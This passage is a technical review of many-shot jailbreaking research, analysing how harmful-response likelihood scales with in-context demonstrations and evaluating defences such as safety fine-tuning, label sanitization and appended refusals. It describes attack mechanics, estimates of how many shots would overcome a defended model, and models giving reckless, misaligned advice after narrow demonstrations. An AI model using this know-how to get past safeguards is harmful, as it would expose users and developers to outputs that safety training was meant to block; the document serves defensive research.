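The comparison is also weak because the curves come from different models. The harmless benchmarks tested the base model that Anthropic later fine-tuned into Claude 2.0, while the likelihood of harmful responses was measured on Claude 2.0 itself. The base model had no safety training for the demonstrations to overcome. A fairer comparison would measure both kinds of task on both models.

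With long answers, the model also learns the wording of the demonstrations through ordinary in-context learning, and this alone could give the total negative log-likelihood its familiar shape. Refusals could weaken along a different curve, such as a sudden drop at 30 shots, and the change could barely show in a total of 500 nats. Yes/no answers contain almost no wording to learn, so they are better evidence for a shared mechanism.

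If one mechanism produces both kinds of curve, a change that steepens one should usually steepen the other. The results for model size are mixed. Larger Claude models had larger exponents on the harmful task, but in an older family of Anthropic models, a formula that gives every size the same exponent fitted the results on TruthfulQA and the maths benchmark GSM8K, though not on the psychopathy questions.

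Experiments that change a model's internals would be even more convincing. For example, researchers could disable the parts of the network that matter most for harmless in-context learning and measure whether the harmful curve flattens too. In May 2026, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* described the mechanism of many-shot jailbreaking as still unexplained by earlier work and proposed its own account.

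### Demonstrations on a different topic

Curves measured with demonstrations on the same topic as the final question don't separate what the model has learned about complying with harmful requests in general from what it has learned about that topic. Anil and colleagues tested this by taking the final question from the deception category and the demonstrations from other categories, then measuring the rate of harmful answers.

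The attack failed when the demonstrations came only from the discrimination category. When they came from every category except deception, which was the target, the rate of harmful responses was about as high as with matched demonstrations. In most repeats of this second test with other target categories, the mismatch lowered the rate, but the rate still rose with the number of demonstrations.

Anil and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity. Examples of compliance on several topics are stronger evidence of a general pattern than examples on discrimination alone, which could reflect something specific to that topic. This is plausible, but the main comparison has only one narrow set, and discrimination may be very different from deception as a topic. The examples may also differ in format. The study's sample answer on discrimination is a paragraph of argument, while those from the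 other categories are numbered steps. A better test would use each category in turn as the narrow set, to separate the effect of diversity from the effect of how different the topics are.

An NLL curve for the mismatched case could show whether the discrimination examples had no effect or made harmful answers about deception somewhat more likely. Subtracting that curve from the matched one would give a rough estimate of how much of the fall in NLL is specific to the topic.

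Researchers have also studied whether narrow harmful examples can make a model misbehave on innocent questions. They call this emergent misalignment and first observed it after fine-tuning models on narrow sets of bad examples. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the version that needs only a prompt. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight examples of an assistant giving reckless advice on either personal finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions, most of them about other things. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the answers were misaligned.

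Misaligned answers made up 30.6% of responses after the finance examples and 32.3% after the sports examples. The effect appeared with all ten sets of examples that Liu and colleagues drew for each topic. It also persisted when they removed every question connected with money, physical risk, health, illegality or a vulnerable person, with rates of 28.6% and 31.4% on the remaining 35 questions. Human raters who didn't know which condition an answer came from found similar rates in a smaller sample.

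The same harmful advice had almost no effect when the prompt presented it as documents to consult, with rates of 0.6% for finance and 0.8% for sports. The effect therefore depended on whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue, not simply on the presence of harmful text. In a further test with finance examples, a log of the assistant's own harmful answers, with no cue to continue them, gave a rate of only 3.9%, while documents with such a cue gave 68.0%. This matters for likelihood curves because a fall in NLL could come partly from exposure to the vocabulary of harmful answers. A control prompt that presents the same answers as documents would show how much of the fall exposure alone can explain.

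This study and the test with discrimination examples measure different things, so their differing results on whether narrow demonstrations carry over to other topics do not necessarily conflict. Claude 2.0 had to answer a harmful request that it had been trained to refuse, and it rarely did so at 8 shots, even with matched demonstrations. Gemini had to give a bad answer to a question that it would have answered anyway. Demonstrations may change a model's character more easily than they overcome its refusals, although the comparison is loose because the models are almost three years apart.

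### Newer models

No one seems to have published a likelihood curve of this kind for any frontier model released in 2026. The newest model with a detailed set of curves is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024. Outside researchers usually can't get the necessary token probabilities from the leading closed models. The companies that train these models have them, and could publish a curve alongside the other safety tests for each release.

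The measurements available for newer models are mostly rates and scores. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a many-shot test with 0 to 256 demonstrations on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The test compares ordinary models with versions that have some weights pruned. The ordinary models' answers became more harmful as demonstrations were added, which matches the older results. Pruning reduced the harmfulness, with the largest reductions at the low and high ends of the range.

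According to the pruning paper's title, harmful responses depend on a mechanism of their own. This is compatible with Anil and colleagues' hypothesis of a shared mechanism, since ordinary in-context learning might determine which behaviour the model adopts while other weights produce the harmful content. If so, it might be possible to weaken many-shot jailbreaking without weakening in-context learning. The crucial evidence would be that the pruned models' learning curves on harmless tasks are as good as before pruning.

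The same test shows how much a rate can depend on the judge. One common measure counts an answer as harmful if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals, and another asks a classifier whether the text is harmful. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* found neither reliable in this setting, because a damaged model may repeat harmful material from the hundreds of exchanges in its prompt without answering the request. The study used StrongREJECT instead to score its many-shot results. A likelihood measurement avoids this problem because the target response is an answer to the request.

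Liu and colleagues found large differences between models. Besides Gemini, xAI's Grok 4.1 showed a clear effect, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weaker one with examples of false beliefs. They found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. In a group of Qwen and Mistral models with public weights, demonstrations had no consistent effect even at 128 shots, and most of the models refused or became incoherent. The uniformity that Anil and colleagues found across five models in 2024 therefore doesn't hold for this kind of misbehaviour. These tests didn't measure whether the models would answer harmful requests, so they don't show whether GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 resists many-shot jailbreaking.

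Adding more examples didn't always increase the effect, either. In Gemini, the finance examples worked best at two to eight shots, and the effect shrank in longer prompts as refusals became more common. A power law can't describe this pattern because, with a positive C and α, the predicted NLL of a harmful response can only fall as demonstrations are added.

One possible explanation is that models recognise a long run of reckless answers as an attack more easily than a short one. Developers have also had time to train against such prompts, since Anil and colleagues told many of them about the method after discovering it. We can't tell from Gemini's answers which explanation is right, or whether the likelihood of a fixed harmful response would have turned upwards at the same point. The model may have started to refuse more often while the wording of the harmful answers, which makes up most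 of the NLL, kept becoming more predictable.

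## What safety training and other defences do to the curve

To isolate the effect of safety training on the curve, a developer has to measure the curve repeatedly while training a single model, because finished models from different companies differ in too many other ways. Anil and colleagues did this at Anthropic, first with ordinary safety training and then with training aimed at many-shot prompts. Both kinds of training raised the intercept and left the exponent about the same. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* later reported nearly the reverse for a small Meta model, where the slope flattened and the intercept hardly changed.

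### Ordinary safety training

Anil and colleagues took snapshots of a model during supervised fine-tuning and during reinforcement learning (RL). The training was meant to make the model helpful, harmless and honest in general, and included no special defence against many-shot prompts. At each stage, they measured the NLL of insulting answers with up to about 32 demonstrations. For RL, they also measured the NLL of answers to requests in the deception category.

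The curves rose as training went on but did not become flatter. (Anil and colleagues write in one caption that the intercept decreases, but their text and plots show an increase.) RL seems to have had the larger effect. The curves for insults lie between roughly 100 and 160 nats for RL and between roughly 100 and 120 for supervised fine-tuning. Some Bayesian accounts explain this pattern by supposing that training changes only the model's prior over behaviours, which is the weight it gives each behaviour before it sees any demonstrations.

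Safety training can keep most of its effect at 32 shots even if it leaves the exponent unchanged. Suppose RL raises the NLL of an insulting answer at 2 shots from 115 to 155 nats, and the exponent is 0.07 before and after. At 32 shots the two values are about 95 and 128 nats, so the gap has narrowed from 40 nats to 33.

But the opening of a refusal added about 7 nats in the earlier example, so the demonstrations could have removed the refusal entirely. The remaining 33 nats would then come only from a change in how the model phrases things. These figures are invented, but the real curves are ambiguous in the same way.

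Anil and colleagues also saw no significant shift in the floor K during either kind of training. They say a defence would be effective if it raised the floor or lowered the exponent. They don't publish the fitted values, so it is hard to judge how firm the finding about K is.

### Is the model safer or only more confident?

RL can raise the NLL of harmful answers without making a model more likely to refuse. It often makes the model put more probability on its most likely next tokens and less on the rest. Text by other writers then becomes less likely whatever its topic, and this includes the target responses, which another model wrote.

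Anil and colleagues checked this by changing the softmax temperature T, which divides the model's scores before they are turned into probabilities. A higher T evens out the probabilities. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1 have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 2. The unlikely token's NLL falls from 2.30 to 1.39, and the likely token's rises from 0.11 to 0.29. If RL had done little more than make the model overconfident, measuring at a higher temperature should reverse most of the rise in the intercept.

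Claude 2.0 was measured on the insults dataset at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. The best temperature, 1.3, lowered the intercept only slightly compared with how much it rose during RL.

A uniform gain in confidence is probably not the main cause, but a change of style still could be. RL might teach a model to open politely or to format its answers as lists, and no single temperature would reverse those preferences.

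### Training against many-shot prompts

Ordinary safety training may contain few prompts full of harmful demonstrations, so training on such prompts could plausibly work better. For supervised fine-tuning, Anil and colleagues built prompts with 1 to 10 demonstrations and a final question, which they always paired with a harmless answer. The demonstrated questions, the demonstrated answers and the final question could each be harmful or benign, giving eight kinds of prompt. They wanted a model that answers harmlessly whatever the context contains but can still use long contexts.

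Tests of this result used up to 30 demonstrations and covered all four pairings of harmful and benign questions and answers. For each pairing, the final question and the scored answer were of the same kind as the demonstrations.

| Questions | Answers | Curve after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | Higher, with about the same slope |
| Benign | Harmful | Higher, with about the same slope |
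| Harmful | Harmless | Nearly flat |
| Benign | Harmless | Nearly flat |

The curves for harmless answers are flat because, after enough training, the model predicted those answers about as well without demonstrations as with them. Training also made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained no demonstrations, but adding demonstrations still made them more likely.

The length of the training prompts doesn't fully account for this. If training had taught the model to ignore up to 10 harmful demonstrations, the curve should stay flat up to 10 shots and then fall. Anil and colleagues report no such bend and describe the exponent as largely unaffected.

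The RL version of the experiment used a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet been through RL. Many-shot prompts with up to 10 demonstrations replaced the usual harmlessness prompts in the training mix, and a preference model (a separate model that scores answers) penalised harmful answers. Over 200 training steps, the intercept rose and the exponent again stayed about the same. The results were similar when many-shot prompts made up as much as half of the mix.

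This experiment also contains a partial control for style. The NLL of harmless answers rose during RL too, even though the training rewarded harmless behaviour. Anil and colleagues think the model's writing style had probably drifted away from that of the test answers. The same drift would make the harmful answers less likely too, so some of the rise in their intercept probably reflects style rather than refusal. Comparing the two rises would give a rough idea of how much. The plotted range is wider for harmful answers (about 250 to 330 nats) than for harmless ones (about 240 to 280), which suggests that drift doesn't explain all of the rise for harmful answers.

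Anil and colleagues conclude that none of these methods gives long-term protection, because enough demonstrations would still overcome them. They leave open whether a different kind of fine-tuning could do better.

### A fine-tuned model with a flatter curve

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* describes an attempted defence in which researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in a single pass over about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts in which an assistant answers harmful questions (8 to 49 demonstrations) or insults the user (8 to 65), and each ended with an appropriate reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles that the model had to solve from examples in the prompt. On the many-shot prompts, training raised the probability of only the final reply.

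Half of the many-shot prompts used the model's standard labels for the speakers, and half used random substitutes. The substitutes matter because a company that hosts a model can strip the standard labels from users' prompts, a defence the study calls input sanitization, and an attacker then has to invent other labels.

The tests used 0 to 48 demonstrations from four datasets. Harmful1 and Insults contained new examples from sources that the training had also used, while Harmful2 and Harmful3 came from other sources. The table shows how much the logarithm of the per-token NLL changes each time the number of demonstrations doubles.

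| Dataset | Before fine-tuning, substitute labels | After, standard labels | After, substitute labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | −0.022 ± 0.002 | −0.011 ± 0.002 | −0.013 ± 0.001 |
| Harmful2 | −0.003 ± 0.001 | +0.010 ± 0.001 | +0.003 ± 0.001 |
| Harmful3 | −0.007 ± 0.002 | +0.002 ± 0.001 | +0.001 ± 0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 ± 0.001 | +0.001 ± 0.001 | +0.005 ± 0.001 |

With standard labels, the original model's slopes were at least as steep as those in the first column, so fine-tuning flattened the curve in every comparison. In four cases the new slope was clearly positive, meaning extra demonstrations made the harmful answer less likely. The model may have learned to treat a long run of harmful answers as a reason to refuse.

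Fine-tuning barely changed the intercepts. With substitute labels, the intercept for insults was 0.37 both before and after, and on the harmful sets it changed by at most 0.05.

Harmful1 is the exception. About half of its slope remained after training, even though the training used examples from the same source. Much of the remaining slope may come from the model learning the wording of the answers in its prompt, since training a model to refuse puts little pressure on it to stop learning their style.

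Generated replies improved as well. The researchers generated replies to the target questions after 48 demonstrations (28 for Harmful3), always taking the most probable next token, and asked two other language models whether each reply was appropriate. With standard labels, the judges called 44–46% of the original model's replies inappropriate on Harmful1, 29% on Harmful2, 21–22% on Harmful3 and 96–97% on Insults. After fine-tuning, the figure was 4% or less on every set. Without fine-tuning, forcing the attacker to use substitute labels reduced the figure to 1% or less on the harmful sets, but only to 54–73% on Insults.

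#### Side effects

A model that refuses everything would also resist many-shot prompts, so the researchers tested for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. They used 200 harmless requests that look alarming and 200 toxic ones from a benchmark called OR-Bench. Fine-tuning significantly reduced over-refusal, and the model still refused toxic requests about as often as before.

The fine-tuned model also kept its ability to learn in context. It did as well as the original on a parity task, in which the prompt contains up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each followed by the matching string of "odds" and "evens", and the model has to work out the rule. This is evidence, though not very strong evidence, that harmful in-context learning can be blocked without damaging the useful kind. The training mix included number puzzles to protect this ability, and a parity task is similar to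 a number puzzle. Learning a tone of voice or a format from earlier assistant turns would be a harder test, because it is closer to what the fine-tuning suppresses.

There are hints that fine-tuning made the model worse at harmless conversation. Its scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, did not change significantly. But in side-by-side comparisons of replies in long, friendly conversations, the judges preferred the original model's reply 52–59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18–23%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. The researchers expect that more varied harmless examples would fix this.

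#### A flat curve can mislead

The researchers also tried a version of the training that raised the probability of some of the harmful demonstrations. They hoped it would help the model tell a fake assistant's words from its own. This version flattened the curves very effectively, and the sampled answers still looked good, but the researchers dropped it because the model might be learning the harmful behaviour.

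The curve can also be flatter because the model has trained on the text of harmful answers. Such a model can already predict their wording, so it learns less from demonstrations. The same thing happened with the harmless answers in Anil and colleagues' experiment. The main version of the training avoids this problem because it never rewarded the harmful text. Still, a slope near zero is reassuring only if the NLL of the harmful answers is also high.

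Another defence in the study left the training data unchanged and added vectors to the model's internal activations to mark which text came from the user and which from the assistant. These vectors either had no effect on the attack or also disrupted ordinary in-context learning. Including them in fine-tuning didn't reliably improve on fine-tuning alone.

### Why the two studies disagree

The amount of training is an unlikely reason. Anil and colleagues used up to about 1.07 billion tokens for targeted supervised fine-tuning. The later study's 4,000 examples would total about 33 million tokens even if each one filled the 8,192-token limit that the study gives for its model.

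The length of the training prompts is a better candidate explanation. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30. The later study trained on up to 49 or 65 and tested on 48, which is within its trained range. Its flat slopes are good evidence that fine-tuning works within that range, but little evidence about prompts several times longer. Prompt length still doesn't explain why Anil and colleagues' curve has no bend at 10 shots, where their training range ended. Their training seems to have failed to flatten the curve even within that range.

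*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports that a model fine-tuned without the substitute labels does not generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible, because a model that sees only one format may learn to refuse when it meets that format, whereas training on varied formats pushes it towards ignoring harmful examples in general. The varied formats would also explain why the slopes flattened on Harmful2 and Harmful3 as well.

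The models differ too. Llama 3.1 8B is small, and Anil and colleagues found that smaller models had smaller exponents, so its slope may have been shallower to begin with. The researchers themselves suspect that the original model resisted substitute labels partly because it couldn't follow them.

The later study fits a straight line to the logarithm of the NLL, which assumes a floor of zero, so a change in the floor would look like a change in slope. Suppose that the per-token NLL is 1.0·n^(−0.2) + 0.5 before fine-tuning and 0.2·n^(−0.2) + 1.3 afterwards. Both curves start at 1.5 and have an exponent of 0.2. At 48 shots they have fallen to 0.96 and 1.39, and straight lines through the end points have exponents of 0.115 and 0.019. The slope seems to have dropped by five-sixths although α never changed. This may hardly matter for safety, since Anil and colleagues would count a higher floor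 as a success. However, a change in the floor can't explain the positive slopes, because no curve of this form rises with n.

The choice between summing the NLL over an answer and averaging it per token probably matters less, and only if answers vary in length. A refusal takes up a smaller share of a long answer, and per-token averages give long answers less weight, so a change in refusals would be easier to see in those averages. This effect would be in the same direction as the disagreement.

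One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would fine-tune four copies of an open model with a long context window, one for each combination of prompt length (up to 10 or up to 50 demonstrations) and labels (with or without substitutes). They would then test the original and all four copies on the same target responses, with up to several hundred demonstrations, and fit the curves with and without a floor. If the curves kept their slope for the copies trained on short prompts but flattened for the others, the length of the training prompts would explain the difference. If the labels made the difference at both lengths, the later study's explanation would be right.

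The most important result would be how the 50-shot copies behave past 50 shots. If their curve stays flat to 400 shots, that would mean fine-tuning can teach a model to stop learning from harmful examples. If it starts to fall again soon after 50, that would support Anil and colleagues' view that training only postpones the problem. Repeating the experiment on a larger model would show whether the result depends on model size.

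### When the fine-tuned model might give way

The slope that remains on Harmful1 implies that enough demonstrations might still overcome the fine-tuned model. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* puts the number at about 256, which would take about 32,000 tokens, four times the context window that it gives for the model. The estimate assumes that harmful answers start to appear on this dataset when the per-token NLL falls to about 1.0. With the values from the study, the fitted line is:

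log NLL = 0.10 − 0.011 × log₂ n

At 256 shots, log₂ n is 8 and the logarithm of the NLL is 0.012. The study doesn't state the base of its logarithms, but the NLL is 1.01 if they are natural and 1.03 if they are base 10, both close to the threshold. The line reaches 1.0, where the logarithm is zero in any base, at about 550 shots. This estimate is very sensitive to the slope. It becomes about 210 shots with a slope of −0.013 and about 2,200 with a slope of −0.009, the two ends of the slope's confidence interval.

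The study gives the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, far below the figure in Meta's documentation, and this is a bigger problem for its reassuring conclusion. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on this family, gives a window of up to 128,000 tokens for the largest model. Meta's specifications, reproduced on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, list the same length for the 8B model, and NVIDIA lists it for the exact version in the study.

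The smaller number may come from a software setting. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, hosts a packaged copy of the model with a default of 8,192 tokens and a maximum of 128,000. The study doesn't report whether its researchers used such a setting.

The study's figures imply 125 tokens per demonstration, so a 128,000-token window holds about 1,000 demonstrations. The projected crossing at 256 or 550 demonstrations is well within that limit, and researchers could test it directly instead of extrapolating.

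The threshold of 1.0 is also doubtful. The study gets it by interpolating between two results for the original model, which behaved almost perfectly at 48 shots with substitute labels and gave about 94% appropriate answers at 4 shots with standard labels. But the judges rated only 92–95% of the original model's answers appropriate with no demonstrations, so the 4-shot result doesn't show that the attack had started to work. And at 48 shots with substitute labels, the logarithm of the NLL was −0.06, already past the threshold, while 99% of the answers were still appropriate. The fine-tuned model might resist far more shots than the projection suggests, or far fewer if the flattening doesn't extend beyond the length of the training prompts.

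### Defences that change the prompt

A company can also add text to each prompt without changing the model's weights. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and prompts with 8 to 205 demonstrations. One put 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal, at the start of the prompt. The other put a warning about possible tricks at the start and a short reminder at the end.

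At 205 shots, the harmful-response rate was 61% without a defence, 54% with the refusals and 2% with the warnings. (Anil and colleagues say in one place that the questions came from the deception category and in another that they came from all four categories. The 61% fits all four better, since the rate at 205 shots in the main experiment averaged 59% across the four categories and was 73% for deception.) The warnings also kept the rate low at shorter lengths. Anil and colleagues did not measure how often the warnings made the model refuse harmless requests, and they recommend testing this before anyone relies on the method.

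Twenty refusals may be too few against 205 harmful answers, but their position may matter just as much. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* proposes SafeEnd, a defence that adds one harmful request and a refusal at the very end of the prompt, after the user's question. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the harmful-response rate on HarmBench was 63.5% with no defence. The demonstration lowered it to 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. The warnings in Anil and colleagues' test also included a sentence at the end, and it would be useful to know how well that sentence works without the opening paragraph.

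SafeEnd had few side effects. The same Llama model's over-refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. MUSE, a training-based defence in the same comparison, raised these rates to 28.0% and 17.0% and still left a harmful-response rate of 25.0% on HarmBench.

The study also tested SafeEnd with 32 to 256 demonstrations on four models. Without SafeEnd, the rate for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 22.0% to 39.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 shots. With it, all four models stayed at about 4% or below. The shot counts may be unreliable, because the study's main results report 39.5% for Qwen at 32 shots, while its text on longer prompts reports 22.0% at the start of the range, which is also 32 shots.

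All these results are rates from sampled answers, and no published study seems to have fitted an exponent with one of these defences in place. A low rate at one shot count doesn't show whether a defence raised the intercept C or lowered the exponent α. For example, on a yes/no question with C = 10, α = 0.5 and no floor, the harmful answer has a probability of 50% at 205 shots. A defence could reduce this to 2% by raising C to 56 or by lowering α to 0.18. The probability would return to 50% after about 6,500 shots with the higher intercept, but only after about 3.7 million with the lower exponent.

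SafeEnd's steady rates up to 256 shots are encouraging, but a slow rise would be easy to miss at rates this low, so we can't tell from them which of these has happened.

Measuring the exponent would be straightforward on an open model, but it would take more compute for SafeEnd and the closing reminder. Their text has to come directly before the target response, so each number of shots needs its own pass, as in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Refusals at the start of the prompt don't require separate passes, because everything after them can stay unchanged.

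## Mathematical accounts of why harmful responses become likelier

A power law describes how the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful response falls as demonstrations are added, but doesn't explain why. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. In one, the network averages the demonstrations, and the average becomes more reliable as their number grows. In the other, the model treats each demonstration as evidence about which kind of behaviour to continue, and updates its predictions roughly following Bayes' theorem. The two accounts make different predictions about very long prompts and about how many extra demonstrations an attack needs after safety training.

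### Averaging the demonstrations

The averaging account, which Anil and colleagues set out in an appendix, is a deliberately simple picture of how a language model might learn from its prompt. The early layers of the network condense each demonstration into a vector (a list of numbers) at its last token. One attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, averages all n vectors with equal weight and passes the result to the final question. The later layers then produce the answer using only the question and this average. The account simplifies earlier findings, from prompts of about ten examples, that a single vector can represent a task.

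If the vectors are v₁ to vₙ, the head's output is

hₙ = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n

When the demonstrations are random draws from a large pool, hₙ is a sample mean. By the central limit theorem, its error around the pool's true mean v shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The probability of a harmful response is some smooth function f of hₙ, and a Taylor expansion approximates f near v. With a single number in place of a vector, this gives

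f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + f′(v)·(hₙ − v) + ½·f″(v)·(hₙ − v)²

Averaged over many random prompts, the errors above and below v cancel, so the middle term disappears. The squared error averages s²/n, where s² is the variance of the vectors. This leaves

average probability ≈ f(v) + f″(v)·s²/(2n)

The gap between the probability and its limit therefore shrinks as 1/n. If the limit is 90% and the probability is 50% at 1 shot, the probability should be 80% at 4 shots and 87.5% at 16, because quadrupling the number of shots cuts the gap to a quarter. Unless the limiting probability is zero, the NLL approaches its floor at the same rate, following a power law with an exponent of 1. Harmful responses become more likely only if f curves downwards near v. That is plausible when v is close to the point where compliance is most likely, but the model doesn't guarantee it.

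Anil and colleagues describe a second route to the same exponent. The head also gives some attention to a marker at the start of the text. If the marker receives w times as much attention as one demonstration, its share of the average is w/(n + w), which is close to w/n in a long prompt. Unlike the first route, this one doesn't depend on variation between demonstrations. A likelihood curve for prompts that repeat a single demonstration could distinguish the two, because only the start marker would still produce a 1/n approach to the limit.

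The prediction that the exponent is 1 for every task and model fits the published yes/no curves badly. The psychopathy plot extends down to an NLL of 0.0001, and a curve spanning the whole plot would have an average exponent of about 2.4. With an exponent of 1, an NLL of 10 at 1 shot would fall only to about 0.08 at 128 shots, and adding a floor would slow the fall further. The individual curves may cover less of the plot, but even one that fell from 10 to 0.01 would need an exponent of 1.4.

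The curves for long answers have the opposite problem, with an exponent of about 0.08 if there is no floor. A high floor could make these curves fit the model, since the fall from 560 to 400 nats fits an exponent of 1 if the floor is 397.5 nats. But about half of the fall would then come with the second shot, and the NLL would be 418 nats at 8 shots, compared with 473 on a straight log-log line. Anil and colleagues left testing their model to future work.

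In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) give another reason to reject averaging as the real mechanism. They found that curves that level off at both ends fit real models better, whereas averaging predicts a pure power law, which has no finite value at zero shots. Their conclusion seems too strong, because the 1/n formula is an approximation for long prompts, and the start marker's share, w/(n + w), levels off as n approaches zero. The steep yes/no curves are a better reason to doubt the averaging model.

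### How long a prompt has to be

The Bayesian account starts from the idea that a language model has learned several ways of behaving from its training text, and that the prompt shifts the weight between them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used it to prove that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour to which the model gives some weight, however small. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

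P = ρ·P₋ + (1 − ρ)·P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and ρ is the prior weight of P₋. The proof also assumes that text from P₋ is distinguishable, meaning that each sentence is on average at least β nats more likely under P₋ than under P₊, and that P₋ remains ill-behaved after every possible prompt.

Now suppose the prompt consists of text typical of P₋. Each sentence adds at least β, on average, to the log-odds of P₋ against P₊. The log-odds start near ln ρ, so they reach zero, where the two components have equal weight, after about ln(1/ρ)/β sentences. To bring the model's average behaviour score, on a scale from −1 to 1, within ε of the worst level that P₋ guarantees, the theorem gives a length of

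(1/β)·(ln(1/ρ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Cutting the prior from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the first term, because that term depends on the prior's logarithm. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Llama models that ln(1/ρ) is 18 to 30 and β is 5 to 20 nats per sentence. Even the highest ln(1/ρ) and the lowest β put the crossing at six sentences.

Other protections also have limited effect in this framework. Reassuring text at the start of the prompt raises the length of text needed to elicit a harmful response, roughly in proportion to its own length. One estimate is about one and a half extra sentences for each reassuring sentence, plus a smaller term. If the developer samples several answers and keeps the least harmful one, the required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

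Wolf and colleagues checked the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract the true components, so they used a copy of the model fine-tuned to be disagreeable in place of P₋. As the prompts grew longer, the chat model's predictions converged on those of the fine-tuned copy. They estimated a crossing after about three sentences, close to where the behaviour actually changed. This supports the general picture, but they acknowledge that the copy isn't a true component, and being disagreeable is very different from answering a harmful request.

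The assumption that P₋ keeps behaving badly is also a strong one. A model could ignore its context and write a harmful sentence one time in a million. Every harmful sentence would have a non-zero probability, but no prompt could change how often one appears. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it has no persistent ill-behaved component. So the fact that a language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero doesn't show that safety training must fail.

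The theorem also does not establish that the prompt that works is a list of harmful demonstrations. In the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model described earlier, extra demonstrations made some harmful answers less likely. The theorem could still hold for this model, since a run of harmful demonstrations may have become evidence for refusing while some other prompt would still succeed. This possibility makes the theorem hard to refute by experiment. A theory of the likelihood curve has to specify the effect of each demonstration.

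### A curve from Bayes' theorem

Arora and colleagues derive such a curve for any number of behaviours, and two are enough to show how it works. Let ρ be the prior of the harmful behaviour. Let pₕ be the probability of a demonstration under the harmful behaviour and pₛ its probability under the safe one. Arora and colleagues assume that demonstrations are independent given the behaviour, and that they are all identical. Under the harmful behaviour, n demonstrations then have a probability of pₕⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the harmful behaviour against the safe one after n demonstrations are

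odds(n) = ρ/(1 − ρ) · (pₕ/pₛ)ⁿ

The weight on the harmful behaviour is W = odds/(1 + odds). The next response comes from one behaviour or the other, so its probability is

P(harmful response | n shots) = W·pₕ + (1 − W)·pₛ

Real models don't learn at exactly this rate, because they process text token by token and some examples are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply n by a fitted efficiency coefficient, written η here, so the odds become ρ/(1 − ρ) · (pₕ/pₛ)^(ηn). When η is 0.1, ten demonstrations shift the odds as much as one would at η = 1.

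If pₕ = 0.8, pₛ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, each shot adds 0.1 × ln 80, or 0.44, to the log-odds. With a prior of 0.001, the log-odds start at −6.9, so the odds are even after 6.9/0.44, or about 16 shots. With a prior of one in a million, the log-odds start at −13.8 and the odds are even after about 32 shots. The table shows the probability of the harmful response in both cases.

| Shots | Prior of 0.001 | Prior of 0.000001 |
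|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 43% | 1.1% |
| 24 | 78% | 3.8% |
| 32 | 80% | 45% |
| 40 | 80% | 78% |
| 48 | 80% | 80% |

Both curves are S-shaped and level off at pₕ, which corresponds to an NLL floor of −ln 0.8, or 0.22. With no demonstrations they are almost equal, although one prior is a thousand times the other, because even the safe behaviour gives this response a probability of 1%. The prior in this account therefore differs from the zero-shot likelihood, and a developer who measured only the zero-shot likelihood could miss most of what safety training had done.

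#### Adding shots or multiplying them

Cutting the prior by a factor of 1,000 moves the whole curve about 16 shots to the right, and another cut of the same size would move it another 16. In a power law, however, a higher intercept multiplies the number of shots needed. In the earlier yes/no example, doubling C quadrupled the number of shots needed for a 50% chance, and it would do the same for a 10% chance.

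Researchers could test the two-behaviour model against a power law by measuring how many shots a language model needs to reach a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of a harmful response, before and after safety training. If the two-behaviour model is right and training changes only the prior, the two counts will differ by the same number of shots at every level. If a power law is right and training changes only the intercept, they will differ by the same factor.

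Which model is right matters most for long context windows. In the two-behaviour example, training would have to lower the prior to about 10⁻¹⁹⁰ to move the 50% point to 1,000 shots. In the power-law example, slightly more than doubling C would move it from 208 shots to 1,000. So if the two-behaviour model is right, lowering the prior is a much weaker defence than the power law implies.

The curves also approach their limits at different rates. Near the top of the Bayesian curve, every 8 extra shots divide the remaining gap by about 33. In the averaging model, doubling the number of shots halves the gap. On log-log axes with the floor subtracted, the Bayesian curve bends downwards more and more steeply, while a power law stays straight. Anil and colleagues report that their yes/no curves became straight at high shot counts, which is evidence against the simplest Bayesian law.

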